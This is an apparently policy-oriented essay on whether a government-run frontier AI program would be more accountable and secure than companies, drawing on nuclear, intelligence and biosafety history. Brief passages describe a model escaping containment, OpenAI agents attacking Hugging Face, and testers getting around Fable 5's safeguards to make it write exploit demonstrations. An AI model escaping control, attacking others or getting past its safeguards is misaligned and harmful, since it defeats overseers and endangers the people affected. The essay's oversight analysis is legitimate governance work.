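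High turnover could be especially harmful in AI, where an appointee might leave soon after learning how the laboratory works. Gilmour and Lewis mention that in 1999 a presidential advisory board blamed security lapses at the Energy Department partly on frequent changes of appointees. That department oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and is a likely home for a government AI program. But a new AI agency would also lack experienced career managers at first, so their usual advantage over appointees might take years to develop.

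These ratings have serious limits. The White House produced them, though Lewis argues that any political bias would probably favor the president's own appointees. Appointees also tend to run larger and more expensive programs. Lewis adjusted for program budgets and found no sign that the gap arose because appointees got the hardest jobs. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when he used the broad grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", instead of the numerical scores and included all his controls.

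The ratings also don't measure caution about rare catastrophes. A program could earn a high score by setting clear goals and meeting them on time, and a reckless AI laboratory might do both. Research and development programs received the highest ratings. Lewis suggests this may be because politicians find research hard to understand and so interfere less. If so, an appointee would also find it harder to notice a dangerous experiment.

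### What appointees can do that career managers can't

The best argument for appointees is their authority to stop a program. A career manager in a government laboratory might recognize warnings like those at OpenAI and still hesitate to halt a project that the president had announced. An appointee with access to the White House can settle the matter quickly and make other agencies cooperate.

Appointees also give Congress and the public someone to blame. When several committees of career staff make a decision, no one person may be responsible for it. An appointee can testify, resign or be fired. Gilmour and Lewis cite the argument that career civil services can become secretive, insular and slow to change, and that outsiders bring new ideas. Laboratory staff who had spent years building a model might need an outsider to ask whether they should run it.

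An agency could have a career manager run the laboratory day to day and give an appointee the power to stop work. The appointee would have to explain each decision to continue after a serious warning. Lewis notes earlier research suggesting that career managers and appointees who work together may correct each other's biases, although his own study didn't test this for dangerous research.

### Who can dismiss whom

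The power to dismiss officials makes them easier to control, but it can also make them afraid to report bad news. Lewis found that programs whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, a larger gap than the one between appointees and career managers. Only 7 percent of the programs in his data had such a chief, and those programs may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some distance from the president can improve management.

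Fixed terms offer that distance only if the president can't end them early. The Supreme Court took up this question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, after President Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The commission's founding law allows a president to remove its members for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Defenders of a broad removal power argue that it strengthens accountability, because voters can't fairly hold a president responsible for officials the president can't dismiss. But if presidents could remove officials at will, a fixed term couldn't protect the head of an AI laboratory who refused to hurry.

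Inspectors general are even more important for near misses. They audit and investigate agencies from within, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In a classified laboratory, an inspector general might be the only independent person able to discover an accident that appointees wanted to hide. But the Trump administration fired inspectors general in 2025, according to *AI in Government* on Schneier on Security. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons before removing one, but not to prove misconduct, so an inspector whose report would embarrass the White House has little job security.

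Some of the administration's allies also worry about how political change could affect AI oversight. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says it wants Congress to authorize the federal center that tests AI models and protect its mission from "political turnover". Otherwise, a future president could change the center's purpose as easily as the current one did.

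### The restriction of Fable 5

A Commerce Department order in June 2026 showed how appointees use their power over a frontier model. About a week before the order, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra training to refuse harmful hacking requests and a separate filter to block them. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the department had ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the security expert Alex Stamos, reports that Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers.

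The Commerce Department issued the order, but it is unclear who made the decision. The Cairo Review concludes that White House officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised the process. The government said it issued the order because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it gave Anthropic no evidence or details. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly warned officials after its own testing.

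Stamos had organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. He said Amazon had persuaded Fable 5 to find individual software flaws and write short demonstrations of how to exploit them, but had not obtained complete attacks. He said other models on sale, including Chinese ones, could do the same. He suggested that officials might have panicked about a danger they didn't fully understand, or might have wanted to punish a company that was out of favor after its dispute with the Pentagon. Stamos works for an AI security company and isn't neutral, and some of the government's evidence may be classified. But nothing in the public record rules out either explanation.

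Anthropic had few ways to contest the order, and customers who had lost access had even fewer. Stamos contrasted Anthropic's position with that of Boeing, which knows why aviation regulators have grounded a plane and what it must do to get the plane flying again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet to get Fable 5 back on the market. It could sue, and Stamos considered the government's legal authority very thin, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had good reasons to avoid another court case against the administration.

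The order was still in force on 16 June, when Stamos suggested that officials accept the small changes Anthropic had already made to the filter, declare victory and lift the order. The Cairo Review describes the restriction as temporary and says it left no settled way to resolve the next disagreement between a developer and the government.

The episode supports the claim that appointees can stop a dangerous model quickly. It is much less reassuring about public accountability, which requires officials to explain their decisions to people who can challenge them. Caution was also easier here than it would be in a government laboratory, because Fable 5 was Anthropic's product and Anthropic bore most of the cost of restricting it. An appointee who halted a government project would have to explain the delay to the president who had ordered the project.

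## Can Congress and the press see into a secret program?

If a government AI laboratory had an accident like OpenAI's, and both the president and the appointee in charge wanted to keep it quiet, voters could punish them only if somebody outside the executive branch found out. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on Congress and reporters to find out. They predict in their paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that public AI would probably receive more oversight from Congress, the courts and the media than Silicon Valley's AI does. That is plausible for a public option that operates openly, but much less so for the classified facility they have in mind for dangerous models.

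### Police patrols and fire alarms

Congress has four main tools for overseeing an agency. It can set the agency's budget, question officials at hearings, issue subpoenas ordering people to hand over documents or testify, and pass laws that require the agency to report regularly or give notice before it acts. Most of these tools work better when members already suspect something, because they have to know which program to cut or which document to demand.

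In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways Congress discovers problems. In "police patrol" oversight, as the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* explains, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain about them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they spend time reviewing activities that mostly harm nobody.

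Secrecy makes problems less likely to be noticed because fewer people are in a position to see them. If ten outsiders each have an independent 20 percent chance of spotting a problem, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. If secrecy leaves only two people watching, that chance falls to 36 percent.

Grossman and Simon apply the two models to intelligence agencies in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008). Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence is "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the government. He contrasted this with the scandal over wounded soldiers' care at Walter Reed hospital, which Congress learned about from The Washington Post, not the Pentagon.

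The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 alerted outsiders to a possible misuse of AI because it took place in public. This allowed Common Cause, a campaign group, to write its *Congressional Oversight Letter re DOD AI* (2026), which urged Congress to look into whether the government could use frontier AI for mass surveillance and lethal force in violation of the law. If the head of a classified laboratory refused the same request from the Pentagon, telling a campaign group about it might be a crime.

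### Who in Congress gets to know

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes three levels of congressional access to secrets. All members can see some material, the intelligence committees can see more, and the most sensitive material goes to the "Gang of Eight", the top Republican and Democrat in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The executive branch often decides by itself, without clear rules, which group to tell, and it sometimes informs members but not their staff.

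Special access programs are secret programs with tighter restrictions than an ordinary top-secret clearance imposes. The Pentagon has to report on them every year to the committees that handle defense policy and spending, and notify those committees 30 days before starting a new one. But the defense secretary can leave the most sensitive details out of these reports and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. These eight legislators can't consult outside experts about what they hear. If the Pentagon ran a frontier AI program this way, they would have to judge for themselves whether its safety tests were any good.

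Even members of Congress with full access may learn little. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart studied why Congress still oversaw intelligence poorly a decade after the September 11 attacks. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held only 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that took office in 2009 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Members must read classified documents in a secure room, and a committee staff member guessed that fewer than half of them did so.

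Zegart says this is because the work wins no votes. Members can't tell constituents what they do on the committee, and it brings their districts no roads or jobs. They also have little time to learn the subject, because the House limits how long they can serve on its committee. The Senate had a similar limit until 2005. Between 1975 and 2008, 15 percent of the Senate committee's members served for ten years or more, half the proportion on the Armed Services Committee.

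Expert staff could make up for some of this. But the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, couldn't audit the CIA for more than 40 years, and only 73 of its employees had the clearance required for the most sensitive intelligence. Congress also has less technical advice than it did before 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment.

Secrecy also weakens Congress's control over budgets. One set of committees examines what agencies do, and another, the appropriations committees, provides the money. Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell that agencies treat the two like parents: "If mom says no, go to dad." The Senate Intelligence Committee twice voted to cancel a spy satellite program whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators overruled the committee. One senator said the defense appropriators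 usually spent about 20 minutes reviewing the entire intelligence bill. If a program were open, members who lost such an argument could take it to the public.

These figures are old, and counting hearings is a crude way to measure oversight. Zegart acknowledges that the count misses phone calls between staff, as well as bad ideas that officials drop because they fear a hearing. Grossman and Simon add that members can shame officials effectively in private. Voters are also far more interested in AI than in how spy agencies work, so members would have better reasons to learn about it. But they would still depend on officials for the facts about a classified laboratory. Former senator Mike DeWine said of intelligence officials, "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions."

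### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

Supporters of a centralized AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which most of Congress funded without knowing it. At first the War Department used money Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944 it needed more, so senior officials asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill, and the leaders put it under the heading "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the number of legislators who knew at seven or eight. Edmondson read the floor debates and found nobody who questioned the item.

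Some members of Congress did try to investigate the Manhattan Project. Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste wanted to visit the plutonium works in Washington state. The War Department refused, and War Secretary Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman learned what the project was when he became president.

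Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, was harder to put off. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how the department tried to placate him. By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, so members of Congress were hearing rumors from their constituents. Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, went to see him with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Patterson told Engel that he didn't know the project's nature himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough list of costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

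Engel finally visited the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson is wary of some of Groves's claims.

Engel had noticed unexplained spending, so he asked about waste. He couldn't ask about radiation or the bomb's use because he didn't know there was a bomb. Similarly, members who noticed an AI program's electricity bills might hold a hearing about the cost of a data center without learning that the model inside it had tried to escape.

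The project also leaked more than its reputation suggests. According to Aftergood (2014), it led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. But wartime censorship and patriotism kept the story out of the newspapers. Edmondson recounts that when House Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of the informed members talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't.

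Congressional staff told Edmondson that such a secret would get out today because members want attention. She is less sure, because officials would share it with only a few senior members, who tend to be discreet, and the government still funds some secret work through budget items that don't describe it.

### A powerful committee that shared the agency's goals

After the war, Congress gave itself much better access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the nuclear program from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of everything it did. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reports that scholars have called the committee one of the most powerful in congressional history. From 1951, the AEC had to submit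 certain decisions to the committee 30 days before acting on them, which gave Congress time to block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the procedure Congress often used to do this was unconstitutional.

The Joint Committee guarded its information even from other members of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

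The committee was well informed but not skeptical. Its members wanted more nuclear power and more nuclear weapons, and they often pushed a cautious AEC to expand faster. The committee's closeness to the AEC and the Pentagon shocked Symington, as did the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who promoted nuclear submarines. One member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which policies the committee decided and which the AEC did. Because the committee helped run the program, it had a reason not to expose the program's failures.

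The AEC also had a conflict of interest, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a growing number of critics in the 1960s said the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and the choice of sites. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in separate agencies. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that divided the AEC, according to Wellock and Boyle's official history (2025), and the new regulator began work the following January. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

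A government AI developer that judged the safety of its own models would repeat the AEC's mistake, but Congress could avoid this by giving a separate agency the power to stop the developer's work. Congress's own oversight is harder to fix. Members who volunteer for a committee on frontier AI may well be those who most want the country to build it, particularly if they see the program as a race with China. The AEC's critics also concentrated on civilian reactors, which stood near towns and needed licenses. They had far less information about weapons plants.

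### Telephone records

Congress had no permanent intelligence committees until 1976. Before then, it largely trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans helped end that practice and bring about the permanent committees.

The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records tested the new system. The records, which the agency began gathering in 2001, showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what callers said. In 2006 a secret court began approving the program under the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand records relevant to an investigation.

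The intelligence committees knew about the program well before the public did. In 2009 they learned that the agency had broken the court's rules by checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Before Congress voted to renew the law in 2010 and 2011, the administration prepared classified explanations for all members to read. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee offered briefings but didn't pass the explanation on to the rest of the House, so some members probably voted without understanding what they were renewing.

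Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, objected but couldn't tell the public why. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

Three months later The Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, had leaked. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it could find no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program, and Congress voted to end it a month later.

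Elected members and judges knew about the program and accepted it, so defenders of the system can say it worked as intended. But the members who disagreed had no way to appeal to voters, and the judges heard only the government's side. An E-International Relations essay that describes the leaks as a fire alarm says members of the intelligence committees routinely become "cheerleaders or ostriches". For AI, the worry is that a few members would know about a dangerous experiment and approve of it.

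### The Senate's inquiry into CIA detention

From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used waterboarding and other brutal methods on some of them. It told only the leaders of the intelligence committees about the methods until September 2006, when it briefed the other members on the day President Bush made the program public.

Press reporting led to a much deeper investigation. In December 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked into the tapes and in March 2009 voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. In December 2014 the committee published a summary. The committee found that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information, and had wrongly held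 at least 26 of its 119 known prisoners.

The CIA disputed many of these findings. Most of the committee's Republicans dissented, partly because the staff had interviewed nobody. The CIA had searched computer files that the staff were using for the inquiry, and its director later apologized. The full report is still classified.

The inquiry shows that Congress can uncover what a secret agency did if it has determined members, expert staff and access to original documents. But the summary was published 12 years after the program began. The prospect of exposure can also lead officials to destroy evidence, as happened with the tapes, and not only to act more carefully. The equivalent at an AI laboratory would be deleting an agent's logs.

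### Reporters and nuclear secrets

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the nuclear program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. There is little sign that the patients knew what they were receiving. In an April 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission directed staff to keep secret any document about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

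Parts of the story came out in the 1970s, and a congressional subcommittee's staff published a report on radiation experiments in 1986, but few people paid attention. Then Eileen Welsome, a reporter for The Albuquerque Tribune, spent years identifying some of the patients and published their stories in November 1993. Within weeks the energy secretary promised to open the records, and President Clinton soon appointed a committee to investigate. Welsome's reporting got a response that the congressional report had not, but it came almost half a century after the experiments, when most of the patients were dead.

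In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. A federal judge blocked the article for more than six months, until a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case.

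Morland wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate, while the judge feared helping more countries build the bomb. Some facts about a dangerous AI model, such as how to make it design a pathogen, would raise the same fear. Accountability mostly requires facts that would not, such as whether the model had escaped, but a law like the Atomic Energy Act could make both kinds secret.

### Classification and leaks

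Officials classify information when they judge that disclosing it would harm national security. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade them from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see a classified document and so can't tell why an official classified it.

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts properly classified material, and an agency may even refuse to confirm that a record exists. The government can also withhold secret information from courts. When the widows of three civilian engineers killed in a 1948 bomber crash sued, the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. The government later declassified the report, which contained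 evidence of poor maintenance and nothing important about secret equipment.

Guariglia (2026), of the digital rights group EFF, argues in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* that secrecy already hides the government's use of AI in this way. Guariglia warns that plaintiffs and independent auditors can't examine the systems' training data or surveillance uses, so the public might never hear about the systems' errors.

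The remaining way to learn about a secret program is through leaks, but the Espionage Act of 1917 lets prosecutors charge people who leak defense secrets, and courts don't let defendants argue that the leak served the public interest. Reality Winner, a contractor who gave reporters one classified report on Russian hacking, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records.

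The Pentagon has also made ordinary reporting harder. In October 2025 it told reporters with building passes to accept rules that let it revoke their passes for seeking information that officials hadn't approved for release, even if it was unclassified. Nearly every major news organization, including Fox News, refused and handed in its passes. The New York Times sued in December. Reporters can still cover the Pentagon from outside, but they have fewer chance conversations with its staff, which are often how reporters first hear that something has gone wrong.

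### Seeing into a company

Companies can also withhold their training methods and test results as trade secrets, and no general law makes them answer a reporter's questions. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them, and it usually exempts confidential business information that they give to agencies. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. Executives told staff and the board but not the FBI, and the public found out from The New York Times more than a year later.

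Secrecy is greatest before a model is released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best models for internal use, since a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to a company kept private than sold. They recommend that companies share information about these models' abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies. They note that their concerns would still apply if the government took over the companies' work.

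Contracts can also silence staff. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice soon after the report. Such a reversal would have been less likely at a classified laboratory, where people who break their secrecy agreements could go to prison as well as lose money.

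California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. But it covers only staff whose jobs involve assessing or handling serious safety risks, and it doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, but the public can't request these summaries.

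A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, offer reinstatement and double back pay to people who lost their jobs for speaking up, and override contracts that waive these rights.

A state law like California's generally couldn't bind a federal laboratory, so staff could lose some protection if frontier work moved into one. Federal law does protect government employees who take secrets to approved recipients, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. Grossman and Simon found that Congress depends on such tips, but they quote a congressman who said whistleblowing isn't a respected tradition in intelligence agencies.

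The table compares the main ways in which outsiders might learn about a dangerous model.

| Route | Private company | Classified government program |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's budget power | Little, except through federal contracts | Strong on paper, but weak if few members know what the money buys |
| Subpoenas from Congress | The company can't claim executive privilege | The president may claim privilege, and the Justice Department may decline to prosecute officials who refuse |
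| Regular reports | Some, to California and other governments that require them | Required by law, but sometimes only to a few members |
| Lawsuits | Judges can order the company to produce documents | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Investors | Listed companies must disclose important risks | None |
| Staff who talk to reporters | They may lose their jobs or face a lawsuit | They may go to prison |

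Congress is better placed to monitor a government program than a company, because it controls the program's funding and can demand to know everything, as the Joint Committee did. But more people and institutions can publicly expose problems at a company, including customers, investors, courts, rivals and former employees. In July, for example, Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. A company is therefore hardest to see into before anyone outside notices a problem, whereas a classified program may remain hard to see into even after that.

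It would be easier for Congress to inspect companies than to let outsiders watch for problems in a classified laboratory. Congress could require developers to report on unreleased models and admit cleared inspectors, without changing who owns the companies. Outsiders could see into a secret program only if the government made it less secret.

### Internal alarms

A government program could instead set up internal warning systems. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should run such a project but suggests ways to make one safer. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, a system for alerting the president to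 threats. In its first year, CRITIC reportedly cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel, where a representative would speak for them anonymously. Hastings-Woodhouse would also protect people who disclosed information because they reasonably believed it would make a catastrophe less likely, a lower bar than the "substantial and specific danger" in current law. Finally, Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to reject a training run.

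The last proposal deals with the shortage of expertise in Congress, since the board's members would understand what they were reading. It would also have caught several of OpenAI's failures, such as the sighting in May that never reached security leaders. But its warnings go to the board, executive branch officials and the project's own auditors, not to Congress. It would improve the program's management more than its public accountability, unless the board also had to report to a congressional committee.

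### What the next Congress plans

Congress may soon use its powers over AI more vigorously, because Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. Grossman and Simon explain that members of the minority can't issue subpoenas by themselves, so officials often ignore their awkward questions. From January, the committee chairs who control subpoenas will come from the party that opposes the president. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas to follow. Congress can investigate without the president's approval, though new laws will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

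Most of this attention will probably go to the companies, as there is no government developer to investigate. But Congress can also examine the agencies that get early access to frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* describes a 2026 hearing where a lawmaker promised that the subcommittee would closely watch how CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, carried out its part of the new access arrangements, including whether it was turning what it learned from the models into practical advice for power companies, hospitals and other essential services. The subcommittee can pursue that question mostly in public, because the people who receive the advice can say whether it helped.

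## Have governments handled dangerous technology more safely than companies?

Weak outside scrutiny would matter less if government laboratories handled dangerous things well without it. Sitaraman and Pascal believe the government is "generally quite good" at this, citing nuclear weapons, cyber weapons, disease samples and state secrets. Its record in these areas is uneven. It has done best with nuclear weapons and worst with things a thief can copy, and AI models can be copied too.

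### Nuclear weapons

The United States has built about 70,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, and none has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. This is impressive given that the Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium, the Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons on board. Engineers also designed better safety devices.

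The absence of a nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because luck may explain part of the record. If the risk had been 3 percent a year, the country would still have had about an 8 percent chance of getting through 81 years without one.

Two later failures involved guarding nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them. In the first, on 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that were due for disposal. Six of the missiles still carried nuclear warheads, and nobody made the checks that would have revealed this. The plane stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana, where ground staff noticed the warheads. By then, the warheads had been missing for about 36 hours without the Air Force knowing.

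The public heard about the flight because officers told the Military Times. The following June, after the Pentagon discovered it had also mistakenly sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan, the defense secretary forced out the Air Force's top civilian and top general. The Air Force later put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a single new command. Officials did answer for this failure, as Sitaraman and Pascal would expect, but partly because of a leak.

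In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium and had time to paint slogans on it. Sensors had detected them, but guards were used to false alarms and an important camera had been broken for about six months. Contractors managed and guarded the site. The Energy Department removed the guard company and later replaced the managing contractor. The break-in therefore reflects badly on contractor-operated sites as well as on the officials who supervised this one.

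### Cyber weapons and state secrets

A hacking tool is easier to steal than a warhead because a thief can copy it onto a memory stick and leave the original in place. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017, it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix a month before the leak, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

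In May 2017, hackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and England's health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

The CIA lost much of its hacking arsenal in 2016 and didn't find out until WikiLeaks published documents about the tools the next year. A jury later convicted a former employee of the theft. Internal CIA reviewers found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing them. They added that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might never have noticed. AI companies are also criticized for putting development ahead of security, but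 the CIA did so without a profit motive.

The US government's worst known loss of personal information came to light in 2015. Hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They took records from the background checks of 21.5 million people, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had described their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, as well as 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The agency's inspector general had warned for years about poor security and in November 2014 had recommended switching off some systems. After the breach, the director resigned, the agency tightened its login rules, and the Defense Department took over the computer systems for background checks.

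OPM was an ordinary civilian office, so its failures reveal little about a classified laboratory. Companies have also lost records on this scale, and neither sector has done well against determined foreign governments. In 2017 hackers stole the details of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau that had failed to install a software fix. American prosecutors later charged four members of China's military with the theft.

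### Disease samples

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. An expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the laboratory's locks and sealed rooms didn't prevent the attack because the attacker had authorized access. After the attacks, Congress tightened the rules on who may work with dangerous pathogens.

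The later lapses were accidents. In June 2014, scientists at a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory sent colleagues anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead. The agency initially estimated that about 75 employees might have been exposed, though none became ill. It closed the laboratory and suspended shipments from its high-security laboratories. A few weeks later, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington.

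A much larger failure emerged in 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent out live anthrax labeled as dead. Dugway had been doing this for more than a decade because its method of killing the spores was unreliable and its tests missed the survivors. The anthrax reached nearly 200 laboratories in all 50 states and nine other countries, counting those that received samples second-hand. The Pentagon stopped the shipments and ordered a review.

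Private companies make similar mistakes. In September 2014, a GlaxoSmithKline vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released 45 liters of concentrated live poliovirus into the sewers. The deadliest known accident of this kind happened at a government site. In 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax, killing at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade.

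These cases suggest that the government's experience with pathogens hasn't given it an obvious advantage over companies. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate for either sector, because nobody knows how many samples each handled or how many accidents each concealed. Dugway is the most worrying precedent for AI, because staff relied for years on a safety test that didn't work. A government or company AI laboratory could make the same mistake with a test for dangerous abilities.

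### Where AI companies stand on security

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at frontier AI companies, about how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Its researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's company. They also defined five security levels based on how strong an attacker each should stop.

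| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
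| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Companies seem to have reached about the middle of this scale. In 2025 Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5, estimated in *Security* (2025) that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though some were well behind. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at roughly SL3, which would not stop a capable foreign state. According to the same article, the unauthorized users of Anthropic's Mythos got in through a contractor's access. These ratings are all estimates or companies' own descriptions, since no company has published an independent audit against the scale.

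Government agencies wouldn't necessarily score higher. The CIA lost its tools to an insider, a threat that SL3 should cover. But a government laboratory with no customers would have one advantage, because it could isolate its models completely, at least until other agencies wanted to use them. RAND's researchers point out that companies need their models to be constantly available online, which limits how far they can isolate them.

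Some of the government's usual methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Thiergart argues that security clearances take too long, that many of the industry's technical staff aren't American citizens, and that dividing up information as strictly as secret programs do would slow research too much. According to a later RAND study, the ideas behind a model are also much harder to protect than its weights, because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories.

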